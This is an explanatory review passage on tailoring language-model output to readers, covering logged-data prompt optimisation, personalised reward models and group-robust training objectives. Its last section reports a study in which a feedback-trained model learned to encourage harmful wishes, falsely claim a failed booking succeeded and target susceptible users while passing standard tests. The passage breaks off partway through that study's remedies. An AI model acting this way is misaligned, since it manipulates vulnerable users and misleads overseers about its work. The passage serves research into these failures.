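Most developers have few trials but plenty of logs, which record what a past system showed each user and how the user responded. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, use such logs to train a *prompt policy*, a small model that picks an instruction for a language model to suit the user and the request. The language model itself is not changed, so it keeps any safety training it has had, and the method works even if the developer can reach the model only through a paid interface.

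The outcome model and the weights used in causal preference optimisation both work poorly on logged data, such as a record of which film descriptions users saw and whether they clicked. The outcome model can be badly wrong for prompts the old policy rarely chose. The weights divide by the old policy's probability of choosing a prompt, so they become enormous when there are many prompts.

Kiyohara and colleagues' method, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), exploits the fact that different prompts often lead to similar sentences. For each record in the log, it goes through these steps:

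1. The current policy draws prompts for that user and request, and the frozen language model writes a sentence from each.
2. The algorithm gives each new sentence a weight that falls with its distance from the logged sentence, measured between their embeddings.
3. It shifts the policy towards the prompts behind the closest sentences, in proportion to the logged reward, and divides by how often the old policy wrote sentences like the logged one.

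A click on one description therefore counts in favour of every prompt that leads to a similar description. Suppose the old policy chose among 1,000 prompts with equal probability, and 50 of them produce nearly the same description. To evaluate a policy that always uses the same one of those 50, plain weighting would use one record in 1,000 and multiply it by 1,000, while pooling the 50 prompts would use one record in 20 and multiply it by 20.

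The method introduces bias because users may respond differently to sentences it treats as alike. A wider neighbourhood gives steadier estimates because it contains more records, but it also groups sentences that are less alike. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, DSO trained on 500 records did better than the alternatives trained on 8,000.

Kiyohara and colleagues also tested the method on film descriptions, using 50,000 records and 1,000 prompts. Averaged over 25 runs, its improvement over descriptions written without a prompt was about five times that of the other methods. But no person read the descriptions. The rewards came from a model trained on users' film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, paired with descriptions that a language model wrote afterwards. Such a model can learn which films a user tends to like, but its training data don't show how the wording of a description changes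 anyone's response.

### PolicyLift

DSO requires a record of which prompt produced each text. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyLift, a method without this requirement. It uses only the context, text and outcome from each record, plus new texts sampled from the system that produced the log. The context is the information available to the system when it generated the text, such as the reader's history or a message asking for help. The estimates will be confounded if anything outside the recorded context influences both the choice of text and the outcome.

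The method has three stages. In the first, a network sorts every logged text into one of a small number of *codes*, such as warm replies and technical replies. Training rewards codes that help predict the outcome. It penalises codes that are rare everywhere and codes that appear only in certain contexts. If only experts received a code, for example, there would be no novices to compare them with.

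The second stage chooses a code for each context. A model predicts each code's outcome there, and the policy picks the code with the best predicted outcome among those the old system would have used with at least some minimum probability.

The third stage turns the code back into a text. The old system writes candidates until one has the chosen code, and the reader gets that text. If the old system uses a code 5% of the time in some context, this takes 20 candidates on average, so the minimum probability also limits the average number of candidates needed. After a fixed number of failures, the method uses an ordinary text from the old system instead.

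This may seem a wasteful way to write a warm reply, but Schweisthal and colleagues prove a theorem that justifies it:

value after deployment = value of the code policy + deployment gap

The *deployment gap* arises when the new texts with a given code differ from the old ones. Suppose 90% of the old system's warm replies to novices were short and averaged 8 points, while the rest were long and averaged 2. Warm replies then average 7.4 in the log. A newly trained generator told to be warm might make half its replies long. Its replies would then average 5 overall, 2.4 points less than the developer expected. If it wrote a kind of warm reply that the old system never produced, the log would contain no information about that kind of reply's effect. Drawing candidates from the old system keeps the 90/10 mixture, so the gap is zero apart from the occasional fallback. Any code policy that is truly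 better than the old system's then stays better once deployed.

The second stage works with estimates, so it may choose the wrong code. The theorem rules out losses from turning codes into texts, but not losses from that mistake. The method also can't improve on the old system's choices within a code, so in the example it would still send novices one long warm reply in ten.

Schweisthal and colleagues measured how much the new policy's value exceeded the old system's on three datasets and compared their method for finding codes with simpler ones.

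| How texts get their codes | Synthetic numbers | Headlines | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive and balanced (proposed) | 0.158 | 0.048 | 0.133 |
| Predictive only | 0.155 | 0.006 | 0.150 |
| Clusters of similar texts | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.090 |
| At random | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.012 |

On the film descriptions, from Kiyohara and colleagues' benchmark, the value more than doubled, from 0.103 with the old system to 0.236. A version of DSO that also used the logged prompts averaged 0.268, but its results varied far more between runs. On the headlines, random codes did almost as well as the learned ones, and the difference is within the margin of error, so that dataset offers little evidence that learning the codes helps.

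Every outcome in these tests was simulated. The headline test used real articles, but each headline's engagement was calculated with a formula. The policy also adapted headlines based on the article, not the reader.

To measure what tailoring adds, researchers would have to compare the tailored policy with the best policy that ignores the reader. A comparison with the old system can include gains that don't require tailoring. If the old system wrote A and B equally often, its value would be 5.5 points, and a tailored policy worth 9 would improve on it by 3.5. But giving everyone A would achieve half a point of that improvement, so tailoring would add 3 points.

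### Reward models for individual readers

Developers who have comparisons instead of outcomes can train a reward model that scores the same text differently for different people. Barreto and colleagues assume that a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of features:

reward of text t for reader h = w₁(h) × φ₁(t) + w₂(h) × φ₂(t) + …

The features φ are the same for everyone, while the weights w are specific to each reader. Kaddour and colleagues' extension of the R-learner also multiplies text features by reader weights, but fits them to measured outcomes instead of choices.

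The developer first learns the features and the raters' weights together, from comparisons labelled with an anonymous identifier for each rater. For each new reader, the developer then keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression, which can work with a few dozen comparisons. Neither step requires anyone to name the features or explain a choice.

Barreto and colleagues also show mathematically that if the number of raters stays fixed, some error remains no matter how many comparisons each rater makes, because more answers from the same people reveal little about anyone else. When everybody has the same preferences, distinguishing between readers doesn't improve the model and usually requires more data.

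They tested the method on UltraFeedback with invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from a rater absent from its training data, the model predicted that rater's choices correctly about 70% of the time. Refitting only the last layer of a standard reward model did no better than the unmodified model, so the features had to come from data that kept each rater's choices separate. Two general-purpose language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at chance level when given the ten comparisons in their prompt.

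In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the raters with publicly available reward models trained on human choices. The personalised model matched or beat the standard one in most cases. However, they had kept only examples on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test covers only prompts where personalisation can help most.

*In-context* adaptation avoids the regression. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, reads a new person's choices as part of its input and predicts the next one. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simplified transformer can stay wrong about some new people even after unlimited comparisons. It summarises a person by an average of their choices, which barely changes as strong preferences get stronger. On a scale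 from −1 (always choosing the first option) to +1 (always choosing the second), a reward difference of 4 in favour of the second option gives an average of 0.96, and a difference of 8 gives 0.999. The fixed linear step that follows can't convert these averages back to 4 and 8.

One proposal is to record how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the standard model of such decisions, the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the strength of the preference. In simulations of people unlike those in the training data, response times raised accuracy from 78% to 89% for a simplified transformer and from 69% to 88% for GPT-2, a small language model. They lowered accuracy slightly for people like those in the training data. In an experiment where 42 participants chose between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy for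 new people from 63% to 71%, given 16 earlier choices.

Sun and colleagues' proof shows only a limit of their simplified transformer, though they present it as a limit on what yes-or-no choices can reveal. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons are varied enough, logistic regression will recover the weights from the same choices. Response times may still help when a reader has made only a few choices.

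Personalisation can also take place in the reinforcement learning stage. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training algorithm, has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of the batch. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead compare each answer with the past scores of answers for the same group of users:

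advantage = (reward − group's past mean) / group's past standard deviation

Suppose answers for a hard-to-please group of users have averaged a score of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every answer in a new batch for a user in that group scores 0.5. Standard GRPO compares the answers only with each other, so it gives each an advantage of zero and the scores provide no training signal. The personalised version gives each answer an advantage of +2, because 0.5 is two standard deviations above the group's average.

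Wang and colleagues' personalised method raised accuracy in predicting which film a user watched next from 71.9% to 75.7%, and slightly narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 12.5 points to 11.3. Another personalised method, variational preference learning, reached a similar accuracy of 75.3% but widened the gap to 23.2 points. When Wang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the group labels with random ones, the benefit of their method shrank steadily and disappeared once all the labels were random, much as misclassification reduces the gain from tailoring. The rewards in their experiments measured whether the model named the right film or wrote something close to a reference text, so they did not measure effects on readers.

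### When disagreement between readers helps

Standard training treats disagreement between readers as noise, but training a personalised model requires some of it. If everyone cares equally about warmth and detail, their choices reveal only each text's combined level of the two, not how much of it is warmth. Comparing the choices of readers with different priorities makes it possible to separate the two.

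Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this into a precise condition for models with shared features and individual weights. Readers' weights must vary in every direction of the feature space that could change which answer is best for someone. If they do, the total error of a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate stays bounded, however long it runs. If they don't, the total error of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. The result assumes a fixed set of users, each with one answer clearly better than the rest, and Kang tested it only in simulations.

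The condition might help explain why the evidence on personalised reward models is mixed. Kang points out that some studies found that they outperform standard models, while Rezk and colleagues found in 2025 that standard models often do as well or better.

### Preferences are not effects

All these reward models predict which text a reader will prefer, not how it will affect them. Suppose readers in S enjoy text A more than B, although A lowers their quiz scores by 10 points and B raises them by 5. A perfect personalised reward model would still favour A for both groups. Every reader would get the text they prefer, but the average gain would be 6 points, without the 3 more that tailoring could add. A personalised model can also be worse than a standard one. If only readers in S liked a flattering but misleading text, a standard model trained mostly on readers in M might never write it, but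 a personalised model would learn to give it to readers in S, whom it misleads.

*NextQuill* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2026) defines a "causal preference effect" as the effect of a user's history on the response that a model predicts or that the user writes. The method uses this effect to find the words in a response that reflect the user's tastes. This can make a model better at imitating someone, but the calculation doesn't include the reader's reaction to the text, so it doesn't estimate effects on readers, despite the word "causal" in the paper's title.

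A developer who wants to tailor text for its effects on readers needs data on those effects. The methods for logged data can use outcomes such as quiz scores as easily as clicks.

### Gains that come from noise

The tailoring gain can't be negative when the developer knows every μ(t, x). In practice the developer has only estimates, and choosing the text with the highest estimate in each group favours texts whose estimates for that group are too high by chance.

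Suppose ten texts have the same effect on everyone, so tailoring gains nothing. A trial gives each text to 100 readers in each of 20 groups, 20,000 readers in total. If the standard deviation is 25 points, each text's mean within a group has a standard error of 2.5. The highest of the ten means in a group is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 3.8 points. Each text's overall mean is based on 2,000 readers, so the highest of those is on average only 0.9 points above the true value. The developer would therefore report a tailoring gain of about 3 points, as large as the real gain for texts A and B.

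Noise can also make tailoring do worse than a single text. Suppose text P is 1 point better than text Q in all 20 groups, again with 100 readers for each text in each group. A developer who decides group by group will pick Q in about 39% of the groups and lose 0.39 points on average. A developer who pools all the groups has a 10% chance of picking Q, so the expected loss is 0.1 points.

Generating more answers makes the problem worse, because the best score among many depends more on luck. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that a system which returns the answer with the highest predicted reward can over-optimise the prediction as the number of answers grows. A fair test has to score the chosen answer by something other than the prediction used to choose it. Barreto and colleagues had their model choose among up to 40 answers and judged each choice by the invented rater's actual rule. The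 personalised model's lead over the standard one grew with the number of answers.

With real readers, the usual safeguard is *held-out evaluation*, which splits the trial in the same way as the earlier checks on estimated effects. The developer chooses both the tailored policy and the best single text on one half, then estimates the value of each on the other half. In the example with ten identical texts, the held-out gain would average zero. Schweisthal and colleagues' theorem limiting the error of PolicyLift's value estimates requires the same separation. The developer loses this protection by trying fifty policies on the second half and reporting the best.

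Held-out evaluation sometimes needs only a few hundred readers. The tailored policy gives B instead of A only to group S, where B does 15 points better. In a trial that splits readers equally between A and B, about 440 held-out readers would be enough to detect the resulting 3-point average gain across all readers, assuming a standard deviation of 25. Detecting an average gain of 0.3 points from a group of the same size would take 100 times as many.

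Held-out evaluation measures the damage but doesn't improve the choice. *Shrinkage* does, by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall average:

shrunk estimate = overall estimate + k × (group estimate − overall estimate)

where k is the variance of the true effects between groups, divided by that variance plus the squared standard error of the group's estimate. Suppose one text beats another by 1 point overall but trails by 6 in a particular group, and true differences between groups have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 50 readers per text in the group, k is about 0.26 and the shrunk estimate is −0.9. The developer should still switch texts for this group, but should expect to gain less than a point from it. With 20 readers per text, k falls to 0.13 and the shrunk estimate becomes +0.1, so the group should get the same text as everyone else.

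To use shrinkage, the developer has to estimate how much true effects vary between groups, which takes many groups or a lot of data. Shrinkage also lowers the average error but makes the estimates for unusual groups less accurate. A small group that responds differently has few readers in the trial, so its estimate moves furthest towards the average and its members are the most likely to receive a text that suits the majority.

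## The case for protecting every group of readers

Text A has the higher average because the gains of four readers in five outweigh the losses of the fifth. Some people argue that a higher average does not justify making one group worse off. A reader in M who gains 10 points cannot pass any of that understanding or well-being to a reader in S who loses 10. If the same readers are in the minority on question after question, their losses also don't even out over time. People who hold this view think the objective should give extra weight to groups that do badly, limit their losses, or guarantee each group a good result.

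The simplest version maximises the effect in whichever group fares worst. If everyone has to get the same text, that means choosing B.

### Maximising the worst group's value

Write V_g(f) for the value of policy f among readers in group g. The *max-min* objective is

max over f of [min over g of V_g(f)]

The rule of choosing the text with the highest minimum value across groups can be applied to effects or to final scores, and the two can favour different texts. Suppose readers in M would score 40 after the control text and readers in S would score 90. Text A leaves M at 50 and S at 80, while text B leaves them at 45 and 95. M has the lower final score with either text, so applying the rule to final scores means choosing A, which harms S. Applying it to effects means choosing B, which raises both groups' scores by 5. A developer who wants to prevent harm should apply the rule to effects.

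The objective also gives no weight to anyone outside the worst group. If the policy can use covariates, giving A to M and B to S has a worst-group effect of 5, the same as giving everyone B. Max-min therefore ranks the two policies equally, although the first gives readers in M another 5 points without making anyone else worse off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a natural tie-break, choosing the policy with the highest average among those with the best minimum.

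*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied this objective to language models. It first learns a reward model for each hidden group of raters by alternating between assigning feedback to groups and refitting each group's model. It then trains the policy to maximise the lowest of the groups' rewards.

They also prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group's preferences by at least an amount proportional to the share of readers outside the group multiplied by how distinctive the group's preferences are. If two groups are equally distinctive, the minimum error is four times as large for a group with 20% of readers as for one with 80%. In their demonstration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and the minority wanted concision. Ordinary training produced a model that wrote very positive text and ignored concision.

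Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. But when groups want different texts, any policy that treats everyone alike, including a max-min policy, falls short of some group's ideal. The max-min objective changes which group that is. According to *MPO* (2025), max-min training is also unstable, because the objectives compete, and computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning.

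Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the separate reward models. They put the reader's group in the prompt, calculate the direct preference optimisation loss for each group, and minimise the largest. Each group has a weight, which the algorithm multiplies by e^(step size × loss) at each step before rescaling the weights to sum to one. With two equally weighted groups, losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and a step size of 1, the second group's weight rises to 0.62 after one step and, if the losses don't change, to 0.73 after two. The policy therefore learns more from the group it currently fits worst. On survey data about global opinions, this method improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the gaps between groups.

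A high loss doesn't always mean that a model serves a group badly, though. If a group is split evenly between two answers, no model can get the group's average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. A second group might be able to reach 0.2, but reducing its loss below 0.69 doesn't improve the objective, which counts only the largest loss. Brodkey and colleagues make the general criticism that minimising the largest loss doesn't bring each group close to its own best result.

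### Between the average and the worst group

Developers don't have to choose between the plain average and the worst group. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a standard family of welfare functions from economics. Applied to groups, it is

welfare = Σ share of group g × h(u_g), where h(u) = u^ρ/ρ, or log u when ρ = 0

Here u_g is group g's outcome, which must be positive, and ρ is at most 1. When ρ is 1, welfare is the average. As ρ falls, gains to badly off groups count for more, because an extra point for group g is worth u_g^(ρ−1). When ρ is −1, a point is worth 2.25 times as much to a reader scoring 40 as to one scoring 60. As ρ falls without limit, the rule approaches max-min.

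Suppose every reader would score 50 after the control text. Text A would then leave M at 60 and S at 40, and text B would leave everyone at 55. For each text, the table shows the score that would give the same welfare if every reader had it.

| ρ | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| 0 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| −1 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| −5 | 50.7 | 55.0 |
| No lower limit (max-min) | 40.0 | 55.0 |

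The switch from A to B comes at about ρ = −0.4, but that figure depends on where the scale starts. If everyone scored 500 after the control text instead of 50, a 10-point loss would be proportionally small, and A would still rank higher at ρ = −1. A developer therefore needs to decide what an outcome of zero means before choosing a sensible ρ.

Fixed weights are simpler, but the developer has to decide in advance who deserves extra weight, whereas a low ρ gives extra weight to whoever is doing badly.

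### Floors under each group's outcome

Another approach is to maximise the average while keeping every group at or above a floor. Suppose the floor is an effect of zero and the policy writes A with probability q and B otherwise. Readers in S gain 5 − 15q points on average, so q can be at most ⅓. The best policy writes A a third of the time, which gives an average gain of 6.7 points for M, zero for S, and 5.3 for all readers together. This protects S only on average, because a reader in S still loses 10 points whenever the policy writes A.

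*Algorithmic Impact* represents each person's preferences as weights on features of a response, and assumes that welfare is the weighted sum of the features the model delivers. It shows that the policy that maximises average welfare subject to floors then also maximises an ordinary weighted average, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. In the example, the extra weight raises S's share from 0.2 to 0.267. The difference, 0.067, is also the number of points by which the overall average falls for each point added to the floor. With more texts to choose from, this loss per point can rise as the floor rises, but it never falls.

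The same analysis used choices that 2,387 people had made between language model responses, and counted someone as harmed if they would have done better with a random choice between the two responses. Ordinary RLHF harmed some people, as did the policy with the highest average welfare and a rule that lets a random person decide. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but this was guaranteed because the calculation imposed the floors on the same estimated preferences it used to measure welfare. Average welfare fell as the floors rose, and a small number of people accounted for the loss. These results come from a calculation with 15 features per response, and the researchers did not train a language model with floors.

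### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Protecting a group requires accurate data about it. Human feedback is expensive, so developers sometimes use a language model to predict what each person would prefer, and these predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues study how to allocate a limited number of human labels when a model predicts the rest.

They define a person's *supervision utility* as 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels, with human labels counting as error-free. They then apply the welfare function above to these utilities. The value of asking person i for one more label is roughly proportional to

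expected reduction in error × priority weight × (current utility + 0.5)^(ρ−1)

Members of a group the developer has designated as important get a higher priority weight. Suppose labels for two people would reduce error equally, their current utilities are 0.7 and 0.9, and ρ is −5. The first person's label is then worth 2.5 times as much as the second's. If the second person has double priority, the ratio falls to 1.26, so the first person's label is still worth more.

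The true labels are unknown in advance, so the method estimates the errors by comparing the labelling model's predictions with those of three larger models. It repeatedly selects the most valuable label to collect until the budget runs out, and Ding and colleagues prove that this maximises the estimated welfare. The table shows their results for one collection of role-played people, with utilities in percent and human labels for 20% of comparisons. The designated group is a random tenth of the people.

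| How the budget was spent | Average | Worst-served tenth | Designated tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Equal priority, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Double priority, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Giving the designated group priority left fewer labels for others, including the worst-served people. With double priority and ρ = 1, the designated group, a tenth of the population, received over a third of the labels. Lowering ρ to −5 returned some of those labels to people whose preferences the data represented badly.

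Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the data. With double priority and ρ = −5, using 20% human labels closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on predicted labels alone and training on true labels alone. But the choice of whom to favour made little difference to the trained policies, and mattered less than choosing informative questions. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the priorities, each measure changed by at most 0.13 percentage points for people in the training data.

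The evidence is also limited because the "human" labels were synthetic preferences of role-played people. Thirteen real people ranked some of the resulting responses and, on average, placed the method's responses above those from random labelling. However, they judged how well a response suited a described person, not how it affected the raters themselves.

### Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback

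Welfare functions and floors are rules for trading one group's interests against another's. A developer who knows which groups a reader belongs to can often avoid the trade by giving different groups different texts. This is easy when every reader belongs to exactly one group, because the developer can train a separate policy for each group, but harder when groups overlap. A 70-year-old nurse belongs to one group that may prefer plain answers and another that may prefer technical ones, but she can receive only one answer. Training separately for every combination of 20 yes-or-no memberships could require more than a million policies, most of them with hardly any data.

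Brodkey and colleagues' method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), learns one policy for all the groups and needs only one comparison from each reader. For a given prompt with a fixed list of candidate answers, it gives each group a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each answer, and a weight. Training then repeats four steps:

1. When a reader arrives, the algorithm mixes the lotteries of the groups that reader belongs to, in proportion to their weights.
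2. It draws one answer from the mixture and another at random from the remaining answers, and the reader picks the better one.
3. In every group the reader belongs to, it moves probability from the losing answer to the winner.
4. It raises the weight of groups whose lotteries would have done better than the mixture in that comparison, and lowers the weight of those that would have done worse.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds. Limiting how far each lottery can move from a reference lottery serves the same purpose as the penalty in ordinary training.

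The guarantee applies to every named group at once. Within each group, it limits how far any single lottery's chance of beating the policy can exceed its chance of losing to it. This limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group and grows only slowly with the number of groups. If readers also choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population holds within each group, measured against that group's own best lottery. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, distortion in that group can approach 1, which means no loss.

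Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside a sample for choosing the groups, which left 3,369 people. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with low to middling coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The algorithm received one simulated comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee won, and the researchers measured welfare with the ratings of people outside the training data. The table shows the distortion in whichever group did worst, averaged over many runs.

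| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| Coffees at random, no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with one group containing everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group got 78% of the welfare its best single lottery would have provided, compared with 93% at 1.08. Serving coffees at random protected the worst group better than either method that ignored groups. Those methods moved towards what most people liked, which raised average welfare but lowered it in several of the smaller groups. Protecting the groups didn't reduce the population's overall welfare here, as GLHF had the lowest distortion for everyone together, at 0.992. A distortion below 1 is possible because GLHF can give different people different coffees.

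A second test used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" and produced worst-group distortions of 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning. A language model playing different personas supplied all the ratings.

These results show that group membership is useful, but the comparison favours GLHF because the rival methods had no information about membership and the researchers chose some groups whose tastes differed from the population's. The theory also explains little of the result. For the smallest coffee group, the guarantee at 95% confidence allows a margin of about 2.5, although no margin can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 200,000 comparisons from that group. The welfare bound gives no finite limit when the higher-rated coffee always wins, as it did here.

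GLHF assumes that the developer names the groups before training and knows every reader's memberships, both during training and afterwards. In the coffee study, people who didn't give their age counted as members of the whole population but of no age group. The guarantee covers only group averages, so the 70-year-old nurse may still get a bad answer. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of reader, all of whom value one answer at 1 and another at 0. The first and second kinds form one group, and the second and third form another. A policy that gives the good answer only to the second kind achieves half the possible welfare in each group but only a third overall, because the second kind counts towards both groups. Adding a group that contains every reader closes this gap.

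### How many individual readers a text might harm

Protecting a group doesn't protect everyone in it. Suppose the outcome is whether a reader answers a question correctly, with a success rate of p₀ after the control text and p₁ after the new one. The new text harms readers who would succeed after the control text but fail after the new one. They can't outnumber those who would succeed after the control text or those who would fail after the new one. If the success rate falls, they must also make up at least the size of the fall. So

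max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

If the new text raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6, the share of readers harmed could be anything from 0 to 0.4. The text might help 10% of readers and harm none, or help 50% and harm 40%. A larger trial would not show which is true, because each reader sees only one of the two texts.

Covariates can narrow the range of possible values for the share of readers harmed, and *What's the Harm?* (2022) gives the tightest limits that a full set of covariates allows. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and the new text lowers the success rate from 0.8 to 0.6 in the first and raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. The overall rates are still 0.5 and 0.6. But the share harmed is between 0.2 and 0.4 in the first group and between 0 and 0.2 in the second, which makes it between 0.1 and 0.3 overall. The developer now knows that the text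 harms at least one reader in ten. Giving the new text only to the second group would reduce the range to between 0 and 0.1 of all readers.

For outcomes measured in points, *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) studies the average effect on the worst-affected share of people, such as the worst-affected tenth. Nobody can identify these people, but conditional effects set an upper limit on the average effect for them. Group S makes up 20% of readers and loses 10 points on average from text A, so the worst-affected 20% of readers must lose at least 10 points on average. They may lose more if effects vary within the groups. Kallus applied the method to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling and found a small average benefit but a negative effect on a substantial part of the population.

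A developer could use such limits in an objective, but requiring a strict guarantee for individuals would rule out many useful texts. Without covariates, the developer could be sure that a text harms no more than 5% of readers only if the control text succeeds at most 5% of the time or the new text succeeds at least 95% of the time.

### Who names the groups

A worst-group rule protects only the groups someone has defined. Suppose a developer sorts readers by age, and each age group is 80% M and 20% S. In every age group, text A then has an average effect of 6 and text B an average effect of 5, so the rule chooses A and does nothing to protect readers in S.

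Naming more groups partly answers this objection, since GLHF can handle many overlapping groups. Chakraborty and colleagues' method finds groups in the feedback itself, but only groups with different preferences, which may not be the groups a text harms. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses no group labels in training. It reports that models fitted the preferences of education groups with few comparisons worse than the overall average suggested. Its method lets preferences vary in strength, so weak but common ones dominate training less. On a dataset of over 1,500 people, the method improved the average across groups without lowering the average across comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee a good result for any particular group.

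Setting a floor for each individual avoids naming groups, but it requires enough feedback from each person to estimate their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact* acknowledges that this also gives power to whoever sets the floors, and points out that ordinary training already gives similar power to whoever recruits the raters. It leaves open who should make these decisions.

### Small groups and the cost to everyone else

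Measuring effects on small groups takes far larger trials than measuring an average effect, and a worst-group rule adds to the problem by selecting the lowest estimate. Suppose a text adds 5 points in each of 20 groups, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 2.5. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.3. A developer could then reject the text to protect a group that it helps as much as any other. Shrinkage, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, reduces these false alarms but can hide real harm to unusual groups. Collecting more feedback from small groups reduces false alarms without hiding such harm, but it costs more.

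Even with perfect estimates, max-min can require large losses for tiny gains. Suppose one text adds 10 points for 99% of readers and 1 point for the rest, while another adds 2 points for everyone. Max-min selects the second, so out of every hundred readers, 99 lose 8 points and one gains 1 point. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and also try a mixture of the average and the worst group.

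This objection is much stronger against max-min than against the other protective rules. If everyone would score 50 after the control text, even a welfare function with ρ = −5 rates the first text well above the other, at 59.9 to 52. A floor of zero also allows the first text, because that text harms neither group, and still rules out giving text A to everyone.

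## The case against optimising on differences between readers

Whether developers optimise for the average reader, tailor text to each reader or protect particular groups, they rely on the outcome they measure. This is often a rating, and a text can get a higher rating from a reader while leaving that reader worse off. A model rewarded for its effect on each reader may learn which readers are easiest to influence. People who worry about this want developers to measure differences between readers when they evaluate a model, but to keep those differences out of its training objective.

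### A text that pleases one group and harms it

Suppose the points for texts A and B are ratings, and that there is a third, flattering text, C. (Some earlier examples called the control text C, but it has no letter from here on.) Text C lowers ratings by 5 points in group M and raises them by 12 in group S. A month later, it also lowers well-being in S by 8 points. None of the texts has any other effect on later well-being.

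| Text | Rating in M (80%) | Rating in S (20%) | Average rating | Later well-being in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 | +6 | 0 |
| B | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| C | −5 | +12 | −1.6 | −8 |

A developer who gives everyone the text with the best average rating would choose C only if S made up more than 59% of readers. A policy tailored to ratings gives A to M and C to S, however small S is. The average rating rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4, so the gain from tailoring appears to grow from 3 points to 4.4. But readers in S lose 8 points of well-being.

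Protecting the worst-off group doesn't help if the developer measures that group's outcome by ratings. If group M gets text A, giving group S text C instead of text B raises the lowest group effect from 5 to 10, so a rule that maximises the lowest effect also chooses C.

Training can teach a chatbot to tailor its answers to different groups of readers even if the objective doesn't mention groups. Conversations often contain clues about the reader, so if each user rates the answer they receive, training for a high average rating rewards tailoring. A group's size affects how easily the model learns what the group likes, but not which text the group rates highest.

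### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces this kind of targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its messages, and then trained it on the conversations with especially high or low ratings, as if users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The experiments used about 128,000 different opening prompts in four settings.

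| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The user making that choice and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
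| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The model learned it within a few rounds of training, and the behaviour became more extreme as training continued. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the therapy setting susceptible. These users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement highly. The others had backgrounds suggesting independence and preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave appropriately with the rest. The targeting also appeared when the backgrounds did not describe the susceptible users as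 gullible, so removing an explicit label from the input would not prevent it.

This kind of behaviour is hard to find by sampling. A tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with the susceptible 2% of users. Standard tests for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) and a test for toxic language showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original.

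### Why the remedies often failed

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have mistaken it for a success.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, reject harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

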